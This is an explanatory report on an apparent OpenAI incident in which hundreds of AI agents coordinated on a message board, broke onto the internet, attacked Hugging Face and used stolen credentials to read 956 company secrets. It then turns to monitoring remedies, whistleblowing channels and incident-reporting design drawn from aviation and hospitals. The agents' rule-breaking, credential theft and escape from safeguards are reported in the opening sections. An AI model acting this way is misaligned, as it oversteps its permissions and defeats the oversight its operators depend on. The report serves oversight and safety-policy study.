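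On present evidence, misunderstanding seems to best explain why the tests continued, and schedule pressure best explains why they had so little monitoring. The two may be related, since people who are short of time are less likely to ask what an odd finding means.

Any judgement of the on-call staff also depends on how many similar alerts they had already investigated and found harmless, which OpenAI has not published. If, for example, they had looked into 200 such alerts from hacking tests that year and all had been harmless, their advice would have been reasonable, though unlucky. It would be much harder to defend if they had rarely seen such an alert.

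### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices. The investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and that about 700 of those took part in the attack.

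This was a serious investigation, but it covered only the agents, not the staff. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed were from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the incidents during training in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Because they were hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers, their work may never become public.

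The account of who knew what in May, June and early July comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Much of it is embarrassing to the company, which makes it more believable, but OpenAI still chose what to include. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed a similar episode, in which its agents took over a German wiki, although some employees had known about it for weeks.

The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. The investigators' account is more favourable. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators said that, apart from redactions they had marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that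 some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from letting investigators in.

OpenAI has not explained whom the internal team told in late May, if anyone, or why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. It is also not public whether the two employees wrote their e-mails before or after that team saw agents on the internet. If they wrote before, the executives were rejecting a general worry about monitoring. If they wrote after, the company already had evidence that agents were breaking the rules, even if the executives had not heard about it.

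Some of this may come out through the courts or state investigations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

Current staff may be less willing to help. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

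### OpenAI's remedies

In the August report, OpenAI promised to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing safety-incident plan. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is, which teams must take part, and who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. A clear rule about restarts could have mattered most on 7 July, if it had required approval from someone who knew about the message board.

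OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. It wants to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

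On 27 June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The new pause rule would have required them to have a positive reason for continuing.

The events of 19 July illustrate what the rule could prevent. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. A pause within an hour of the alert would have prevented the agents from reading those secrets.

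The rule alone might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The on-call staff had attributed the alert to one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so they might have counted it as a false positive. The planned list of behaviours that require escalation should help, because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which is what the staff had found. But OpenAI drew up this list after the breach, and the next warning sign may not be on it.

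False alarms will make the rule hard to keep. Suppose the monitors send 20 severe alerts a week and responders can clear 90% of them within half an hour. They will have to pause work twice a week, which a company can probably tolerate. If they can clear only half, they will have to pause work ten times a week, and researchers with a deadline will have a strong reason to argue for a looser definition of "false positive".

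OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew the outcome of the case it was testing. For its review of past runs, the company had improved the monitors to better detect the kinds of behaviour involved in this incident. Staff also might not have paused the test after a page, since they had already responded to one alert and let the test continue.

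The remedies deal better with information that fails to reach the right people than with warnings that executives reject. More monitoring addresses the two employees' complaint. The protocol covers employees who detect a model misbehaving, but these two were reporting that nobody was looking closely enough to detect it. OpenAI's plan does not describe what should happen when an employee raises such a concern and an executive answers that the tests have to stay on schedule.

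According to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from getting onto the internet. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. This time the company paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

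## Where can staff turn when their managers do not act?

The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring had already written to top executives, who answered that testing had to move quickly. People in that position can try another reporting channel or leave the company.

Staff whose managers do not act can try to change the situation or leave, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice includes both complaining to a senior manager and leaking to a newspaper. Hirschman thought the possibility of exit could make managers listen. But the people who care most about a problem may be the first to leave, leaving fewer people to complain about it.

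The table lists eight routes, starting with the one closest to the manager. Where company rules matter, it mostly follows OpenAI's.

| Route | Who receives the report | What protects the reporter | What she can disclose | Main risk to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More senior manager | Her manager's boss | The company's ban on retaliation | Anything relevant | Her manager's resentment |
| Safety officer | The official in charge of the safety policy | The same ban | Anything relevant | The officer may have approved the decision |
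| Anonymous hotline | Compliance staff | Anonymity and the ban | Anything, but details may identify her | Colleagues guess who wrote |
| Board | Directors, usually through someone else | The ban | Anything relevant | Executives learn that she went over their heads |
| Regulator | A public authority | Company policy, and the law in some cases | What the law protects | Gaps in the law |
| Outside expert | An evaluator or researcher | Little, unless the company approved the contact | What the company has cleared | Dismissal for breach of confidentiality |
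| Press | A journalist | The journalist's discretion, and EU law in limited cases | Officially, nothing confidential | Dismissal or legal action |
| Public resignation | Everyone | She no longer has a job to lose | Opinions, but not trade secrets | Lost income, shares and access |

### Inside the company

The evaluator who noticed run 143 could talk to her lead's boss. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells managers to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly. It bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. An employee who got a poor review six months after raising a concern would find it hard to show whether the review was retaliation or honest feedback. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes an AI insider who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation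 like termination" from using official channels.

Anthropic staff can report non-compliance with the company's safety policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if the report is about the officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The officer also approves releases, so an employee who thinks a release broke the policy has to work out whether her complaint is about the officer.

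OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, takes anonymous reports in writing or by phone, and staff can write back without learning who the sender is. But anonymity would not help the evaluator much, since anyone who knows who ran the test could identify her from a description of run 143. She could leave out the details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report of misconduct, and a vague report about a model would probably be no easier to investigate.

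OpenAI's Compliance team manages the hotline and also receives concerns that staff raise under their own names, so an employee whom Compliance has turned down through one channel gains little by trying the other. Compliance can take a safety concern to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that employees who disagree with the outcome have no stated right to appeal or to approach that committee directly. They could still email a director, but the director would have no duty to answer.

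### Misconduct and disagreement

OpenAI handles misconduct differently from safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to find out whether someone broke a rule.

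A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm someone, whether or not it breaks a law. Gaps in testing and weak monitoring both count, so the policy covers run 143. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy states that this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it, though Compliance will tell an anonymous sender when it has finished.

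This process would suit the evaluator well, because if the release committee had never heard of run 143, Compliance could notice and tell it. The process would have done less for the two employees who complained about monitoring. Executives had already heard them and chosen to move quickly, so Compliance could properly conclude that the right people had made the decision.

This limit is defensible, because safety staff often disagree and a compliance officer is not obviously a better judge of a model than the people who tested it. But someone other than the executives who made the decision could still review whether it was sensible. The board's committee is the natural candidate, but employees can reach it through this process only if Compliance decides to involve it.

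### What other companies publish

AI companies began publishing policies on how staff can raise concerns recently. In June 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, often called the "right to warn" letter. They wanted an anonymous way to raise risks with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. A month earlier, OpenAI had faced criticism for making departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned, a rule it has since dropped, as The Information reported. OpenAI published its first policy that October, and Anthropic published a partial one in December 2025.

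AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed what seven frontier companies had disclosed about their internal channels and found wide variation in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviews. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine companies' policies out of 10, based partly on company survey responses. It covers evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Public policy? | Who reviews a safety report | Are safety concerns that break no law covered? | Score |
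|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, if they breach that policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Not set out in a public policy | Apparently, judging by the institute's scores | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance, with subject experts | Yes, but without a formal investigation | 5.4 |
| Meta | Only in part | Governance staff and two senior AI officials (planned) | Planned, for catastrophic dangers | 4.7 |
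| xAI | No | Not set out in a public policy | It says staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | 1.0 |
| Mistral, Alibaba | No, though both say they have internal rules | Alibaba names a compliance officer | Not stated | 0.5 each |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No | Unknown | Unknown | 0.0 each |

The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which its policy clearly offers. It also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI could not find one in the policy. AIWI seems to be right, since the policy says only that the company checks for conflicts of interest and may notify the board's Audit Committee. If both scores are wrong, the errors cancel and OpenAI's average stays at 5.4.

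The difference in scope between Anthropic's and OpenAI's channels matters more. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety policy. Run 143 did not violate that policy, so the evaluator would probably have to use the forum.

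*Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), by the legal research group LawAI, warned California against protecting only people who report breaches of company policy, because companies would then have a reason to adopt weaker policies. A company's own reporting channel can create a similar problem. When Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause in February 2026, some decisions to carry on without adequate protections stopped being breaches, so staff could no longer report them as breaches.

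Outsiders can't tell how well any of these channels work. All nine companies scored zero for measuring the channels' effectiveness, although AIWI notes that Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy. AIWI also cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Useful figures from an AI company would include how many reports staff made, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who reported had left a year later.

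Some staff don't know the channels exist or are afraid to ask about them. One former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee took the whistleblowing training.

### Evidence from two million reports

The best evidence on whether internal reporting lines work comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports by employees at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The records came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems to over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Anthropic also uses NAVEX for anonymous reports.

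Stubben and Welch counted a system as more active if employees made more reports and gave more detail, and if managers reviewed reports more often. They found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study for the outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the difference between an average firm and one in the top sixth.

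| | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year, all lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
| Following three years, material lawsuits | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

The study found no evidence that more employees went to regulators at firms with busier hotlines. This should reassure executives who worry that encouraging internal complaints will lead to more external ones.

The results do not show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. The most obvious source of error would hide a benefit, because firms with serious problems tend to have both more reports and more lawsuits. But good management could bias the results the other way. Suppose that each year well-run firms have 40 reports and 8 lawsuits, while badly run firms have 20 reports and 12 lawsuits. Firms with more reports would then have fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports.

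Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the risks that matter most at an AI company. Someone who reports a bribe can point to a rule and a payment, and a court can eventually settle the matter. Nobody sues over a concern about run 143, and three years of settlements can't include a catastrophe that has never happened. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) calls the record of these reporting systems mixed and argues that they work only under conditions most organisations fail to create.

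The study still gives companies a good reason to want more reports. It uses a far larger sample than Edmondson's hospital study and supports her finding that a low number of reports can be a bad sign.

### Going to a regulator

OpenAI's policy says staff are always free to report to an outside authority without telling the company first. The policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline, which accepts reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems.

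Some lawyers think employees should go outside the company first. According to AIWI, the National Whistleblower Center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI itself recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. It warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, and that one major US law against retaliation does not cover people who report only internally.

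According to AIWI, about 75% of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had first reported internally. Of the retaliation cases the agency documented, 95% involved people who had reported internally first. If both figures described the same population, people who first reported internally would suffer retaliation about six times as often as those who did not (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25).

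The figures describe different groups, though, and part of the gap is unavoidable because a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about. Most people who raise a concern with a manager never contact the agency, so the figures also leave out the many cases that presumably ended quietly.

The safest route for the employee may be too slow to prevent harm. If the release is a week away, a senior manager who believes the evaluator can delay it the same day, while a regulator would first have to find someone who understands the transcript. Whom the employee tells first matters less when the problem is old or executives are hiding it, and the lawyers' advice is stronger in those cases.

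### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and described a pattern of misconduct. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) cites an allegation, reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, that they shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

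The three researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

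OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said the researchers had broken clear policies and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what they had shared.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers may have sent METR something without permission. OpenAI may also have held outspoken employees to a rule that it would have let others break. To find out, someone would need to see the material, the permissions each researcher had, and how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar things. The board's Safety and Security Committee could check this privately and publish only its conclusion.

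### Where consultation ends and leaking begins

Consulting an outside expert and leaking to one can involve the same document and the same recipient. Suppose the evaluator wants METR's opinion of run 143. She could approach it in several ways:

- She asks how often coding agents open key files they don't need, and reveals nothing about her own test. This is plainly consultation. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for such questions, in which insiders anonymously consult independent experts without disclosing secrets.
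- Briefing METR is part of her job, and she sends a transcript that the company has cleared. This is consultation too.
- Briefing METR is part of her job, and she sends a transcript that nobody has cleared, after deleting whatever she thinks is sensitive. Her job gives her some permission to share information, but it isn't clear how much.
- She sends the same transcript although dealing with METR is not her job. Under OpenAI's policy this would be misconduct, even if METR kept it secret and found a serious danger.

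The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so she broke it if she lacked permission, even if she did no harm. It protects reports to outside authorities, but it defines these as government bodies, which excludes METR, a nonprofit. An employee could therefore send a report to the California attorney general without permission, but might lose her job for sending it to METR, whose staff are most able to understand it. In July, three months before the dismissals became public, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a score of zero for protecting people who report risks to outside AI safety bodies, and gave Anthropic and Google 10 each.

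OpenAI has good reasons to put some limit on what employees share. A transcript may reveal how the company trained a model or how the model evaded a monitor, and an employee who redacts the transcript herself may not recognise which details are dangerous. OpenAI (2026) also cites national security as a reason for prohibiting staff from revealing trade secrets. If every employee could decide alone what to share with any researcher she trusted, the company would have little control over its secrets.

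But strict limits make outside reviews less useful. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach noticed gaps in their transcripts, but outsiders won't always notice them. An employee who tells them that more material exists may keep them from reaching a wrong conclusion. If staff think an unplanned remark to METR could get them fired, METR will mostly learn what the company has decided to tell it. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, because their colleagues can't see what they did wrong.

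The third case in the list is the easiest for a company to clear up. It could give each employee who works with an outside evaluator a written list of what she may share freely and what needs approval, and name a person who must answer requests within a day or two. A researcher would then have little excuse for ignoring the list, and a good defence if she followed it.

### The press

OpenAI's policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, but it acknowledges that EU law may protect people who go public in limited circumstances. This could apply if they reported the matter and saw no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if going to an authority would probably expose them to retaliation or lead someone to destroy evidence.

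Transformer's article on whistleblowing, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that most approach the media only as a last resort. They usually raise the problem informally more than once, and nearly all then try an official channel. Journalists meet an unusual group, because people whose managers fixed the problem have no reason to contact them. Still, this pattern suggests that companies that want fewer leaks should look first at what happened to earlier internal reports.

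A news story can reach directors, regulators and affected customers at the same time, but the source loses control over how people interpret it. An accurate story about run 143 would have to say that nobody knows what the run means, so it would be hard to report well.

The personal risk can last for years. Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of public policy, published a critical book about the company, now called Meta. Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting the book. On stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

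### Leaving in public

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* quotes him saying that AI companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The posts gained attention after Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee, publicly agreed that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger later added that Anthropic, in its risk report, considered current models unlikely to gain such power. The company replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

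In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit had more effect because Hubinger, who stayed, used his voice. A junior researcher who leaves is much harder to dismiss as an outlier when a senior colleague agrees with him. Hubinger could also still raise the matter inside Anthropic, which Coxon no longer could.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in an essay in *The Atlantic* in early October that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He thought new rules would not be enough without a change of culture, and wanted AI companies to have layers of backup like those in nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI replied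 that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson's account deserves more weight on how OpenAI prepares its launches, because he saw 12 of them from the inside. His departure also illustrates Hirschman's worry about exit, because OpenAI lost someone who knew its safety reports well and thought they needed more care.

As reported, neither person who resigned disclosed a specific hidden danger. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, which also bind former employees, may be part of the reason. If the evaluator resigned over run 143, she could say that her company rushed its tests, but she probably could not publish the transcript. Readers could not tell whether she had evidence she couldn't show, and the company could respond with a general assurance because her accusation lacked specifics.

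Resigning also doesn't remove an employee from the danger. Hirschman pointed out that people can't fully exit from something that affects everyone, because they still live with the consequences after they leave. Someone who merely dislikes her boss can escape the problem by taking another job, but someone who quits over AI risk can't. This may be why people who quit over AI risk so often do it publicly.

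## How should an incident-reporting system be designed and tested?

Few people would resign or call a journalist over a danger that someone had already fixed after an ordinary report. Aviation has 50 years of experience collecting such reports from the people who see problems first. But studies of hospitals show that staff can leave most harm unreported even when every hospital has a reporting system.

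### A near miss that only one airline knew about

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines' pilots.

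The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, people in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research on aviation but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 and still runs it, with funding from the FAA. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let the system's analysts hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

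### From report to alert

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. She fills in a form, online or on paper, and writes her name and contact details on a strip at the top. She describes what happened, where and when. NASA (2023) also asks reporters why they think the event happened and how to prevent another one.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. One of them may phone the pilot to clear up a detail. NASA then deletes anything that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report, returns the time-stamped identification strip to the pilot without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. However, NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

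The pilot gains limited protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not seek her report or use it against her. If it learns of the altitude error in some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if four conditions hold:

- She did not break the rule deliberately.
- The event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly.
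- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

The returned strip serves as her proof.

If the report describes a hazard that someone could fix, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever is responsible. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that crews would not mistake a closed area for one in use. But NASA can't order anyone to act. Between 1999 and 2006, recipients responded to only 24% to 36% of alerts each year, according to archived ASRS figures, though some may have fixed the problem without replying.

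NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the system's early days. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. NASA also puts some reports in a public database (fewer than 20%, according to FAA's *Business Rules*) and prints excerpts in a newsletter. It credits the system with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

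### Most harm in hospitals goes unreported

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked hospital reporting systems against an independent count of harm. It randomly sampled 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and doctors then examined 420 cases in detail. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, though not all were preventable.

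The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their incident-reporting systems contained those events. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that 86% of the events were missing, although all 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. The true share of reported events could be somewhat higher than 14%, because some hospitals may have failed to find old reports or been unwilling to hand them over.

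HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025.

| | Patients from October 2008 | Patients from October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Events the hospitals had captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| What counted as capturing an event | A report in an incident-reporting system | A record in an incident-reporting or other surveillance system |
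| Events investigated | 28 of the 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Events that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

In the later study, hospitals had missed 49% of events, and the status of another 16% was unclear. This study also counted harm that hospitals had found without a report from staff, so we can't tell from the apparently large improvement whether staff report more than they used to. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* notes that hospitals had most often flagged the captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%).

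Staff often did not recognise an event as something to report. In the first study, administrators said this was true of 62% of all events. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, and none of the hospitals had a list of events that staff must report. In the second study, hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because the events were known complications of treatment. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

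These explanations don't mention fear, perhaps because the investigators mostly heard from administrators, who may not know when a nurse is afraid to report. But staff at an AI company would surely also fail to recognize some incidents as worth reporting. An engineer who thinks that "agents just do that sometimes" sees no more reason to file a report than a doctor who sees a known complication.

### Why more reports can mean less danger

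The number of reports a company receives depends on how much people use its systems, how often something goes wrong, and what share of those events people report. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1 million tasks in spring, with 40 worrying events per million, and staff report 10% of them, so the company receives 4 reports. In autumn the agents carry out 3 million tasks, with 20 worrying events per million, and staff report half, so the company receives 30 reports. That is over seven times as many, although the rate of worrying events has halved.

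Public counts of AI incidents have a similar flaw. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that they can't show whether an AI system is more harmful or just more widely used, and proposes estimating exposure and harm separately. In aviation, ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. Reports to a programme run by ACSF, an aviation safety group, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) could not determine how much of the fall was due to the season, better safety or lower participation. Differences in willingness to report also explain why Edmondson's hospital units with better leaders had higher error counts.

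A company can estimate how many events it is missing by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose staff report 30 worrying runs in a month, an automated monitor flags 40, and 12 runs are on both lists. Staff reported 12 of the monitor's 40, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all worrying runs, there were about 100 in total, of which about 42 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because staff and monitors both tend to catch the obvious cases.

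### Who reports, and what

Anonymous reporting gives a frightened employee the most protection, but the recipient may be unable to ask her what she meant. If she reports confidentially, the recipient knows her name and promises not to reveal it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) combines the two approaches. Its analysts can phone the reporter before NASA deletes the details that identify her. After that, NASA can't contact her again, even if a report a year later makes hers look more important.

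This arrangement would be hard to copy inside an AI company, where the details of a report often identify its author. A confidential channel run by someone outside the reporter's chain of command seems better, with an anonymous option for people who don't trust it.

It is harder to decide whether reporting should be voluntary or mandatory. A duty to report gives staff an excuse for speaking up and makes staying silent a breach of that duty, but people can't report what they haven't recognised. In HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported*, state rules required hospitals to report an estimated 12% of harm events, but hospitals reported only 1% of all harm events. Most of the events they failed to report had never been entered in their own incident-reporting systems.

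Hospitals often did not report patient harm events to outside authorities, even when they knew about them. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events and reported 5 of them (33%). They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 (9%). The requirement may have increased reporting, though the two groups of events also differed in other ways.

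Voluntary reports are better at revealing why something happened. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* presents them as a complement to mandatory reports and monitoring. An AI company could use both kinds of report by requiring them for a few clear events, such as an agent using credentials that its task did not need, and inviting them for anything else that seems odd. HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events for hospitals to teach staff what counts as harm, but people may mistakenly treat such a list as complete.

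TWA 514 is a strong argument for including near misses, but handling those reports takes a lot of time. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider reporting duties burden both reporters and authorities, especially if someone has to read each report, but they also cite the argument that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe together. ASRS staff read every report briefly and study only a minority closely. An AI company should be able to do the same, although reports from its automated monitors may need stricter filtering than reports from staff, because a monitor can produce thousands overnight.

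### What happens after someone reports

A single intake point is easy to remember and lets one person see that two reports describe the same problem, but several intake points help people who distrust one of them. In the 2012 hospital study, 132 of the 189 hospitals had a general system plus specialised ones, for example for infections or medication errors. The staff responsible for patient safety could not access information about a quarter of events. A company can avoid this by offering several ways to report and collecting every report in one register. ASRS has separate forms for pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others, but they all go to the same office, which merges reports about the same event.

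Severity levels help staff deal with urgent reports first. They can also lead staff to end an inquiry too soon, as the label "customer convenience" did at General Motors. A company could record the harm that occurred separately from the worst harm that could plausibly have followed. Run 143 would rate zero on the first scale and "unknown" on the second. An "unknown" rating should come with a date by which someone must replace it, so that staff don't use it to put the matter aside.

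The team that understands a problem best is often the one that most wants to close the case. Hospitals that decided not to investigate harm told HHS OIG that it was not preventable, that they already knew the cause and had dealt with it, or that it was an expected risk of treatment. These reasons may have been correct, but someone has to check them. For serious cases, a second person with no stake in the launch should agree before the case closes, and the reporter should have a few days to object. This would keep more cases open for longer, so the rule should not apply to every minor report.

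ASRS is weakest at telling people what came of their reports. A pilot gets her identification strip back and may get a phone call, but NASA can't write to tell her what changed, because it no longer knows who she is. She can only look for signs of a change in the newsletter or on a corrected chart. Inside a company, the person who receives an employee's report can do much better. He can confirm receipt, then summarise what he thinks she reported, and finally tell her what he decided and why. The summary takes a few minutes and lets her correct a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it.

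### Blameless review and accountability

In a blameless review, investigators assume that the people involved in an incident acted sensibly given what they knew, and try to find out why their actions made sense at the time. If an engineer gave an agent a password it should not have had, they ask why the software offered it by default and why nobody noticed, rather than whether she deserves punishment. She is more likely to tell them everything if she won't lose her job over it. "Just culture" is a related idea in aviation. A former air traffic executive writing for GAJSC (2025), an aviation safety committee, describes it as encouraging employees to admit unintentional errors without fear for their performance record.

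Such reviews could weaken accountability. A careless engineer may never face consequences, and people harmed by the incident may reasonably want someone to answer for it. Managers can also avoid responsibility by concluding that "the system" failed. At General Motors, where the ignition defect passed through one committee after another, a review that blamed only the process would have spared every committee member from blame.

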